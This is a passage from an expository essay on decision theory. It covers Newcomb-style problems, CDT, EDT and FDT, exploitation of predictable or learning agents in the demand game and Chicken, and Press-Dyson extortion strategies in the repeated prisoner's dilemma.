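He solves this by forecasting one part of her policy, namely what she would do if she saw the million. He fills the box if r(full) = one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Each of the four policies then has a definite result.

MacDermott and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show why this works. Because she sees the result of the forecast, an arrow runs from the forecast to her decision. If the forecast also depended on the decision, a second arrow would run back, forming a loop, which such graphs don't allow. In a *mechanised* graph, each variable also has a node for the rule that determines it, and the rule that determines her decision is her policy. Arrows can then run from policy to forecast and from forecast to decision without forming a loop.

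Once the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, because she will get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 and her choice can't tell her anything more about the contents. But a predictor who is 99% accurate almost always leaves the box empty for such agents, so they average $11,000. An agent who would take one box on seeing the million, and both on seeing an empty box, averages $990,010. FDT recommends taking one box when the million is there, and CDT and EDT agents would commit to doing so before the prediction if they could.

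MacDermott and colleagues separate two features of FDT that produce this result. FDT is *updateless*, meaning the agent evaluates a policy without first taking her observation as given. It also has a broader notion of dependence than CDT, under which changing a program's output changes what every copy of the program does. Each feature can occur without the other, which gives six theories. The last column of the table shows a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

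| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT, taking observations as given | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

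An agent who follows updateless CDT gets the million in either version of Newcomb's problem if her policy causes the forecast. But her policy may not cause it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. No policy she adopts later in life can cause that forecast, so CDT would tell her to take both boxes even if she chose in advance.

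FDT also covers the DNA case and the twin, but it requires information that nobody yet knows how to obtain. An experimenter can estimate the effect of an act by assigning acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no comparable method exists, even in principle, for learning what would change if a program had a different output. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only observed correlations, is probably an adequate substitute.

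### An offer that costs CDT agents money

An agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem misses out on a large sum but pays nothing. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case, the Adversarial Offer, in which she does pay.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can buy one box or neither. The day before, he put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. They both believe that his predictions are right 75% of the time, and she has no source of randomness that he can't predict.

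Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that he predicted she would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ her probability that he predicted she would buy neither. Then

probability of money in box 1 = p₀ + p₂

probability of money in box 2 = p₀ + p₁.

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The box with that probability has an expected value under CDT of at least half of $3, or $1.50. It costs $1, so she buys it.

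But whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that he predicted it and left it empty. She gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average for her dollar, so she loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent treats buying a box as evidence that it is empty, so she values either box at $0.75 and buys neither. An FDT agent also buys neither.

The CDT buyer can follow this argument too, and once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to turn her average loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller predicts on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to call off the sale for $0.20. Under CDT, she treats her own choice on Tuesday as an event to forecast. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so she pays the $0.20, although she could keep all her money by refusing both offers.

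The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. If he correctly predicts which box she will buy with probability 1/2 + ε, he can profit by putting any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other one. With 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If he puts in $2.10, a CDT buyer values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but gets about $0.95 on average from the box she buys.

A CDT buyer would profit by choosing between the boxes with a coin toss that the seller couldn't predict, since she would find the $3 half the time. But CDT never gives her a reason to prefer the toss, because at best she is indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a box herself. A seller who can see her toss the coin can also threaten to empty both boxes if she does. And people who try to be unpredictable often fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2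 million rounds of rock, paper, scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

They also consider ways to repair CDT. If the buyer follows the policy she would have chosen on Monday, she keeps her $0.20, but this doesn't help when the seller makes only the original offer. A more promising repair is to let her consider several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Under its worst distribution, each box is probably empty, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because that is better by $1,000 under every distribution. The Adversarial Offer is therefore a serious problem for standard CDT, but someone can accept that and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

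### A letter that costs EDT agents money

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar trap for EDT, called Evidential Blackmail. It has the same characters as Counterfactual Blackmail, a stock-trading agent and an honest researcher who can predict it perfectly. The agent has heard a rumour about a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and then sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases:

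- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay if it gets the message;
- there is a scandal, and the agent won't pay if it gets the message.

The message states this rule but not which case applies. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

Unlike the virus in Counterfactual Blackmail, the scandal doesn't depend on the agent's policy at all. The policy affects only when the message arrives.

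| The agent's policy | When the message arrives | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | When there is no scandal (99.6% of the time) | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | When there is a scandal (0.4% of the time) | $0.6 million |

Both averages include the 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, which neither policy can reduce. The agent that pays loses a further $99.6 million on average, all of it to the researcher. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't prevent the scandal, and an FDT agent refuses because the scandal doesn't depend on the output of its procedure. Even an EDT agent would commit to refusing if it could choose its policy before learning whether the message had arrived.

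Knowing its own inclinations doesn't protect an EDT agent here, though it might in the smoking example. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a version with a letter about termites, the agent pays even if it already knows it will. The letter links the absence of termites to payment, so refusing still looks like evidence of termites.

David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT leads people to manage the news instead of the facts. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but argue that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't show this, because FDT and other rivals of EDT recommend the same choice as EDT in that case. Evidential Blackmail is better evidence for the objection, because CDT and FDT both recommend against paying.

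### The case for taking both boxes

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, while two-boxers usually leave with a thousand. The traditional challenge to two-boxers is "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?", and Lewis used part of it as the title of a 1981 paper defending them.

Defenders of two-boxing reply that the challenge compares people who faced different choices. One-boxers nearly always choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum, while two-boxers nearly always choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the larger. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. A friend who could see inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to be rich would tell her to take both in either case.

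In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends CDT by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He also constructs a problem in which, he argues, the challenge to explain the missing money succeeds against EDT. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, argued in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, two-boxers aren't at fault for facing a situation that penalises people with rational dispositions.

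A two-boxer can accept that the agent is in effect the leader. Under CDT, she should become a one-boxer before the prediction if she can, but take both boxes afterwards. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce accepts that this change is rational. Having the disposition to take one box is good, but it doesn't follow that taking one box is rational. Someone could just as well give a million dollars to everyone he expects to take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents would get nothing, but few people would think this refuted FDT.

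Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent's opportunities aren't independent of how she decides. The predictor fills the box according to the output of the reasoning she is now carrying out. A two-boxer who says she would have got nothing by taking one box is imagining that a reliable predictor makes a mistake on this occasion. The agent's reasons don't matter to the predictor, so she only needs to be someone who predictably takes one box. They also argue that if it is rational for her to commit to one box in advance, it should be rational to act predictably as if she had. That way she needs no foresight and doesn't have to pay for a means of binding herself.

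The Adversarial Offer strengthens this reply, because the buyer can't blame her expected loss on her opportunities. She could have kept her dollar but chose to give it to someone she expected to profit from it.

Two-boxers reply that the best disposition can still require a bad act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT advises him to refuse, which Schwarz calls insane.

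An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much a good policy can cost on a particular occasion. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that would do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent. She targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who wouldn't. A policy of paying costs $1,000 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $900, so an FDT agent refuses. It does so even after receiving the demand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because an agent that made an exception in such cases would be worth blackmailing. A two-boxer sees it as a clear case of a good policy recommending a terrible act.

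One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on all the payoffs. Both accept that an agent who can settle her policy before the forecast should settle on one box, and that once the boxes are in front of her, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one if the contents are the same. They disagree about which of these comparisons makes a choice rational.

### If she might be the simulation

A CDT agent can also take one box without giving up CDT. If the predictor forecasts by simulating her, she may not know whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

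Cooper and colleagues start with an agent who thinks that each possibility is equally likely and who cares about the money the real agent gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains $1,000,000. If she is real, it loses $1,000. On average she gains

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

by taking one box, so CDT now recommends it. With these stakes, even a probability of 0.1% of being the simulation would be just about enough.

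Cooper and colleagues also describe a less accurate predictor, who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and follows the simulation's choice, so he is right 75% of the time overall. The agent therefore makes the choice once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. This makes it harder to say how likely she is to be the simulation, because philosophers disagree about how she should divide her belief. Halfers still give each side of the coin probability 1/2, so her chance of being the simulation is 1/4. Thirders give equal weight to each of the three choices she might be making, so her chance is 1/3.

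Both groups would take one box at the usual stakes, but they can disagree if the transparent box holds more, say $400,000. Someone choosing a policy in advance would take one box, because that yields 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 on average, while taking both yields $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A thirder also takes one box, because she expects to gain (1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $400,000, or about $67,000, by doing so. A halfer takes both, because she expects to lose (3/4) × $400,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,000 = $50,000 by taking only one. Earlier work showed that, in such problems with exact copies, the best policy in advance is always compatible with CDT if the agent reasons like a thirder.

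Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors who don't run copies of the agent, as long as the forecast varies smoothly enough with the agent's policy. But if a tiny change in her policy can make the forecast jump, then in some cases no reasonable way of assigning these beliefs makes CDT always compatible with the best policy.

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, published in August 2026, the statistician Radford Neal applies the idea of simulation more narrowly. He argues that Newcomb's problem could happen in reality if the predictor used ordinary statistical patterns in people's backgrounds and examination results. Such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but Neal thinks the agent should take both because the predictor's method doesn't involve a copy of her. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating her thoughts.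 If the simulation were conscious and couldn't tell it was a simulation, CDT would recommend taking one box. If the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, she might do best to choose at random.

Neal and Cooper's group can therefore disagree about a predictor who is right 75% of the time. Neal wants to know how the predictor does it. Cooper's group suggests that if something behaves exactly as an agent does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if it isn't a simulation. That suggestion is hard to extend to a table of averages for people of her age and education, because the table doesn't go through her reasoning or anything like it. Neal's distinction seems right on that point, but it doesn't protect a CDT agent from the Adversarial Offer, since a seller with a good enough table could still profit from her.

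### Learning to take both boxes

An agent that learns by trial and error can end up following a theory of rational choice in practice, even though it doesn't need one. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study learners that estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They place these learners in *Newcomb-like decision processes*, where rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action.

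In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes one box with probability q, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. On average, taking one box earns 10q and taking both earns 10q + 5. The learner's average reward is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when it always takes one box. But at every value of q, the learner finds that taking both earns 5 more. It therefore takes both more often, which lowers q and with it the reward from either action. If it started by nearly always taking one box, its average reward falls from about 10 to about 5 as it learns.

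Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it uses is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate for all actions, and it eventually almost always chooses the action it estimates to be best, it can only settle on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The learner compares actions under its current policy and never compares policies with each other, so it can't discover what it would gain as the leader.

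The result depends on the learner continuing to try every action. If it stops exploring, it may never find out that taking both boxes earns more, and it can settle on taking only one. Some learners don't settle at all. In the Death in Damascus problem, for example, the agent must choose between two cities and dies if Death has correctly predicted which one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can't settle on that policy.

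Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some of these learners find the best policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. The trouble arises when the best policy includes actions that aren't best once others have responded to it. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which human drivers reportedly bully because they know the cars are cautious. Suppose a company tested cautious and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers wouldn't know which style a car was using that day, so they would treat it the same either way. The test would measure how each style affected accidents and travel times, but not how drivers would treat a car they knew was always cautious.

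## How a predicted agent can gain from the predictor's accuracy

Drivers who bully cautious cars rely on the cars' predictions. If a car predicts that a driver is about to pull out, it will brake, so a driver who knows this can pull out in front of it. Pulling out becomes safer for her as the car's predictions become more accurate.

### The demand game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and a program that can fully simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. If they add up to more, neither gets anything.

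The human doesn't know how the program works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will predict this and write 1, because any other number would leave it with nothing. She writes 9 and gets $9, and the program gets $1. She has no reason to try 10, because the program would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

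Following UDT doesn't protect the program. A UDT agent chooses its policy before taking any observation into account, but the program works out the human's number instead of observing it. The formal version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein examine goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that some policy leads to each one. Because the human writes 9, the first such proof it finds is that writing 1 earns $1. Soares and Fallenstein call it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

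### What each side has to know

Without prediction, the players would have little basis in the payoffs for choosing a number. The best response to an expected 3 is 7, and the best response to an expected 6 is 4, so any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium. An accurate predictor removes this uncertainty for the human, because whatever number she writes, up to 9, the program will write the number that brings the total to 10.

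She needs to know only that the program forecasts her number accurately and plays a best response to its forecast. From this she can work out its whole policy, which is to write 10 − n when her number is n. She is predicting a policy, but the program acts only on a prediction of her single choice and doesn't take into account how her number would change if its own policy were different. She is in the same position as a proposer who offers $1 to a responder who decides offer by offer.

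If she doesn't know that the program can predict her, the program benefits from its accuracy. If she cautiously writes 3, it writes 7. She can also lose by being wrong about the program's policy. If she writes 9 and the program always writes 5, even when it foresees her 9, both get nothing.

The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game when the predictor makes the offer. A responder who refuses anything below $9 gets $9 from a proposer who knows her threshold. In a discussion of the demand game under the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader points out that a perfect predictor still does better against her than anyone else would. He offers $9 and keeps $1, while someone who offered her half would get nothing. But she may be insisting on $9 only because she knows that he will predict it.

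### Playing chicken with an omniscient opponent

The political scientist Steven Brams described this effect in *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983), where he uses game theory to analyse how a being with divine powers would fare against ordinary people. One of his examples is Chicken. *Modal Chicken* describes the game as one in which two drivers head towards each other, and both die unless at least one swerves. A driver who swerves alone loses face. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the omniscient driver's ranking first.

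| | The person swerves | The person drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The omniscient driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| The omniscient driver drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The omniscient driver foresees the person's choice, and swerves if the person will drive on or drives on if the person will swerve. The person is therefore choosing between a payoff of 4 for driving on and 2 for swerving, and drives on. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) defines it as the fact that, in certain games, omniscience puts a player at a disadvantage if her opponent knows that she is omniscient.

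Of the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties, only Chicken and five others produce the full paradox, according to Brams in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. In these six games, the person gets his best outcome and the omniscient player gets a lower-ranked one, and neither player has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does) that would lead there anyway. Guaranteeing the result therefore takes both the omniscience and the person's awareness of it. In two other games, the person can get an outcome that he ranks higher than the omniscient player does, but not his best one.

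The demand game isn't one of the 78, because it has more options and some ties, but a smaller version comes close to Chicken. In the forum post, the two numbers may add up to at most 3, so the choice is between writing 1 and writing 2. The post calls this a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, but its readers correctly objected that Chicken is a better comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to defection is to defect, so a predictor who foresees defection doesn't give way. The human can gain only if giving way is the predictor's best response to a tough move.

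Brams thought different rules could remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. In Chicken, players who look ahead and can respond to each other with further moves after their first choices can settle on both swerving. He also found a second paradox, affecting six games, in which such moves may not help. Jordan argues that the original paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once and the two choices decide the outcome. That seems right for the demand game, since the program has no later move in which to punish a demand of 9, and new rules would help it by changing the game.

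### When the predictor makes mistakes

The human doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose that the program is right with probability p, and that it writes 5 whenever it fails to forecast her number. If she writes 9, she gets $9 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, which averages 9p. If she writes 5, she gets $5 for certain. She should therefore write 9 if

9p > 5, or p > 5/9 (about 55.6%).

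Writing 6, 7 or 8 fails in the same cases as writing 9 and gets her less when it works. The last column of the table assumes that she knows how accurate the program is and writes whichever number has the higher average.

| The program's accuracy | Her average from writing 9 | Her payoff from writing 5 | The program's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $4.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 55% | $4.95 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
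| 56% | $5.04 | $5.00 | $0.56 |
| 75% | $6.75 | $5.00 | $0.75 |
| 99% | $8.91 | $5.00 | $0.99 |

When the program's accuracy rises from 55% to 56%, it loses almost nine tenths of its income. Further improvement raises its income slightly, but even a perfect predictor gets only $1. If the two would otherwise have split the money evenly, she is exploiting the program.

She chooses based on how accurate she thinks the program is, but her payoff depends on its actual accuracy. If she writes 9 because she trusts the program's reputation, but it is right only 40% of the time, she averages $3.60 when she could have had $5.

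The threshold also depends on what kind of mistakes the program makes. If it picks a number from 0 to 10 at random whenever it has no forecast, even writing 5 is risky, and writing 9 is best once p exceeds 6/17, or about 35%. If its only mistake is to forecast a number 1 too low, every demand fails equally often, and she should write 9 no matter how inaccurate the program is. In the smaller version of the game, the forum post compares an average of $2p from writing 2 with a certain $1 from writing 1, which gives a threshold of one half.

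Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, ran an experiment with a similar structure. The first player states a demand. With a probability that both players know, the second player learns the demand and can only accept or reject it. Otherwise, the second player states a demand without knowing the first. First players asked for less when the second player was less likely to learn their demand, as the calculation would suggest. However, the second player learns of a demand the first has already made, so the results don't show how far people would rely on being predicted.

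### How the predictor can defend itself

The program does badly because it plays a best response to each forecast separately. It could choose a policy over forecasts instead, such as

write 10 − n if n is at most 5, and write 10 otherwise.

A human who knows this gets whatever she demands up to $5 and nothing if she demands more. Her best demand is $5, so she and the program each get $5. The program now has a threshold, like a responder who turns down low offers. If it set a harsher one and gave way only to demands of $0 or $1, a human who knew this would demand $1 and leave it $9.

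But these policies work only if she knows or expects them. If she still thinks the program will give way, she writes 9, it writes 10, and both get nothing. The program can predict this but cannot warn her, so someone who knows very little about the program is hard to deter.

Suppose the program plays many humans, and at first all of them write 9. Giving way earns it $1 per game. If it switches to the threshold of 5, it gets $5 from each human who learns of the policy and writes 5, and nothing from the others. Switching earns more if over a fifth of the humans find out. If none of them do, the program earns nothing instead of $1 per game.

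The program can reduce this loss by randomising. When it forecasts a number n above 5, it can write 10 − n with a probability slightly below 5/n, and write 10 the rest of the time. For example, it could give way to a demand of 9 in 54% of cases. Writing 9 would then earn her 0.54 × $9 = $4.86 on average, so she would do better to write 5. If she writes 9 anyway, the program still averages $0.54. Brams similarly argues in *Immortality and Incomprehensibility* (1983), a later chapter of his book, that a superior being's behaviour can look arbitrary and still be rational, because some games call for random choices.

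The program could also defend itself by writing 5 without predicting the human's choice. A human who knew this would also write 5. But the program would then miss the chance to take more from people who ask for little. It would also have to convince the human that it isn't predicting her choice, which may be difficult for a program known for its predictions.

The table shows what the program earns with each policy against three kinds of human.

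| The program's policy | She knows the policy | She expects it to give way and writes 9 | She always writes 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to every forecast | $1 | $1 | $7 |
| Threshold of 5 | $5 | $0 | $7 |
| Threshold of 5, giving way to 9 in 54% of cases | $5 | $0.54 | $7 |
| Write 5 without looking | $5 | $0 | $5 |

No policy is best in every column, so the choice depends on how much the program gains from humans who know its policy and how much it loses to those who don't. The humans have a reason to avoid learning the policy, which can turn the game into a race to commit. A later section covers this race.

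### Is it really being predictable that helps her?

Some readers of the forum post argued that the human is a perfect predictor too, since she correctly foresees that the program will write 1. They are partly right, because she couldn't safely write 9 without a correct view of its policy. But she knows only one general fact about how it responds, and she couldn't have worked out what it would do in most other games. The error calculation also shows that she can gain even when she doesn't know whether the program will write 1 or 5 this time. The objection explains how she wins, but the program still loses money because it predicts her accurately.

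Other readers thought her predictability was no different from commitment, because the result would be the same if she wrote down her 9, showed it to the program and left the room. One reader cited the game theorist Thomas Schelling's point that a player often gains by visibly giving up some of her options. The program's forecast does affect its choice in the same way as seeing her number would.

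Yet the human doesn't have to bind herself, unlike a responder who has promised to refuse $2. Once the program has written 1, no other number pays her more than 9, so she is never tempted to change hers. The forecast gives her the advantage of moving first. In other games, such as the earlier one where the leader committed to Down, the first player also has to resist the temptation to change her move.

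A third objection is that a rock would do just as well. A rock on a car's accelerator beats any sensible opponent at Chicken, and a piece of paper with 9 printed on it would do as well as the human in the demand game. The opponent who has to swerve is no better off even if some readers are right that a rock can't win because it doesn't want anything.

A more useful difference is that the human would write 5 if she knew the program had a threshold of 5, while the rock's number never changes. Refusing to give way to a rock therefore loses the program $1. Suppose a share r of the program's opponents are rocks and the rest are humans who know its policy. With the threshold, the program averages $5(1 − r), compared with $1 if it always gives way. The threshold is better as long as fewer than 80% of its opponents are rocks.

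The program would do better still if it gave way to rocks and stood firm against humans. To tell them apart, it would need a model of the procedure that produced the number, because the forecast is 9 in both cases. A human who knew that the program made this distinction might send a machine that always writes 9. One reader noted that making yourself dumber to gain this advantage has the same problems as any other way of binding yourself in advance.

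### Commitment at no extra cost

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that an accurate predictor gives an FDT agent the benefits of commitment without a binding commitment. His example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver finds an agent stranded in the desert. She values the risk of dying there at −$1,000,000. The driver will take her to town if he thinks she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. She has no money with her and nothing binds her to pay later, but he can tell with 70% accuracy whether she is lying.

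A CDT agent won't pay once she is in town, because she is already safe. The driver sees through her promise 70% of the time and leaves her behind, so her expected payoff is −$700,000. An FDT agent pays, because she treats the driver's judgement as depending on the same decision procedure as her choice in town. Her expected payoff is

0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700.

The CDT agent could do equally well if she could bind herself to pay while still in the desert, but that usually costs something. An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor considers her decision procedure as visible as a public promise, so she gets the same benefit without binding herself, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argued. Topper adds that this works better the more accurate the predictor is.

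"No cost" here means only that binding herself costs the agent nothing. The FDT agent still pays $1,000 in town, and the driver still leaves her in the desert 30% of the time even though she would have paid. What she gets also depends on the predictor's policy. For example, if the program in the demand game has a threshold of 5, being transparent doesn't get her $9.

The demand game also shows that the advantage isn't limited to FDT. A CDT agent who expects to write 9 believes the program has written 1, so 9 is her best response. But if she expects to write 5, she believes the program has written 5, so 5 is her best response. CDT supports whichever number she already expects to write. An FDT agent chooses 9 because she compares the numbers by how the program would respond to each.

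Topper also tested his argument in an evolutionary simulation of transparent Newcomb, which he treats as equivalent to Parfit's Hitchhiker. CDT and FDT agents played against a predictor, and those who earned more left more copies of themselves. The larger prize was 10,000, the smaller was 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents took over quickly, within 200 generations even when the whole starting population followed CDT.

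If H is the larger prize and L the smaller, Topper's payoffs imply that FDT agents do better whenever

p > H/(2H − L).

With the first set of prizes, FDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than about 53% of the time. Six later simulations used random prizes and an accuracy drawn at random between 50% and 100%, and FDT agents took over in three of them. When the accuracy is below the threshold for the given prizes, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so the two kinds of agent behave alike and neither has an advantage.

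These results follow from the payoffs, and the simulations assume that the predictor can read the agents. Topper argues that people are partly transparent in real life, citing poker, where players would have no reason to watch each other's faces if those faces revealed nothing about their plans.

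## Repeated play: exploiting and misleading a player that learns

When two people play the same game many times, past moves become each player's main evidence about the other, and both may change how they play as they learn. A poker player who can't read her opponent's face, for example, can still study how he has played so far. She can steer him if she knows how he adapts, and she can teach him something false if she knows he is learning from her play.

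### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to steer an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same two players play every round, and each cares about its average payoff. In the paper's version, both players get 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

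Let s_X be his average and s_Y hers. He can choose a number k above 1 and play so that, whatever she does,

s_X − 1 = k(s_Y − 1).

Mutual defection gives each player 1, so with k = 3 he gains three times as much as she does from any cooperation between them. Press and Dyson call this extortion. To do it, he only has to remember the previous round. The last column of the table gives one strategy that enforces k = 3.

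| Previous round | His payoff minus 1 | Her payoff minus 1 | His gain minus 3 × hers | Chance that he cooperates next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only he cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only she cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but a simple count also shows why it works. In a long game, he must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as he switches back. He stops cooperating with probability 4/26 after a round in which both cooperated, and 13/26 after one in which only he did. He starts again with probability 7/26 after a round in which only she cooperated. If a, b and c are the shares of rounds with these three outcomes, then

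4a + 13b = 7c.

The fourth column shows that this is equivalent to his gain minus three times hers averaging zero. Her play changes a, b and c, but the equation still holds. Press and Dyson show that neither a longer memory nor quick changes of strategy help her.

If she always defects, he soon stops cooperating and both average 1. If she always cooperates, he cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so he averages 3.73 and she averages 1.91, the most she can get against this strategy. A higher k raises his average but gives her less reason to cooperate.

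| k | His average if she always cooperates | Her average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

Whether he exploits her again depends on the baseline. Extortion with k = 3 lowers her payoff by 1.09 per round and raises his by 0.73 if they would otherwise have cooperated throughout, but it raises both payoffs if they would otherwise have defected throughout.

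He can also fix her score at any value from 1 to 3. Suppose he cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.2 after mutual defection and 0.4 otherwise. She then averages 2 whatever she does. He can't fix his own score this way. By slowly raising and lowering hers, he could reward any habit he likes, such as some pattern in her last 1,000 moves. If both players know the method, each can hold the other's score at 3, and neither gains by defecting.

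### Who can hold out against an extorter

How well extortion works depends on how she chooses her strategy. Press and Dyson describe an "evolutionary" player, who keeps adjusting her play to raise her own score without considering the extorter's score or strategy. They simulated such a player against an extorter with k = 5, in ten versions that differed in how easily she could change each part of her strategy. She ended up giving him the maximum score of 3.94 in all ten. They had no proof that this always happens, though other simulations gave the same result. The extorter needs no detailed model of such a player and, according to Press and Dyson, can leave his strategy unchanged.

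The evolutionary player resembles an offer-by-offer agent, except that the offer is a whole strategy. Press and Dyson argue that a player has a reason to hold out only if she has a theory of mind and thinks the extorter might change his strategy if she resists. For her, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game in which he proposes k and she can refuse by defecting.

With k = 3, refusing lowers her payoff by 0.91 per round and his by 2.73. If he gives in and switches to k = 1, she gets 1.09 per round more than she did under extortion, so ten rounds of fair play make up for twelve rounds of refusal. If he never changes his strategy, she loses 0.91 per round and gains nothing. His past moves look the same in both cases, so she needs a model of his decision procedure to know whether holding out is worthwhile.

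The word "dominate" in the paper's title can mislead. An extorter never scores less than his opponent, but he may still score badly. Two extorters who meet each average 1, the same as if both had always defected. Shulman (2012), in the blog post *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the paper insightful but complained about the hype and misinterpretation around it.

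### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty people recruited from a first-year biology course, in Kiel and Hamburg, each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The instructions mentioned neither the number of rounds nor whether the other player was human.

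Two of the four programs were extortionate. The other two were "generous", meaning that whenever the players earned less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the program's payoff fell further below it than the subject's did. Against all four programs, a subject could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Subjects | Program's average per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong extortion (k = 3) | 16 | €0.192 |
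| Mild extortion (k = 1.5) | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

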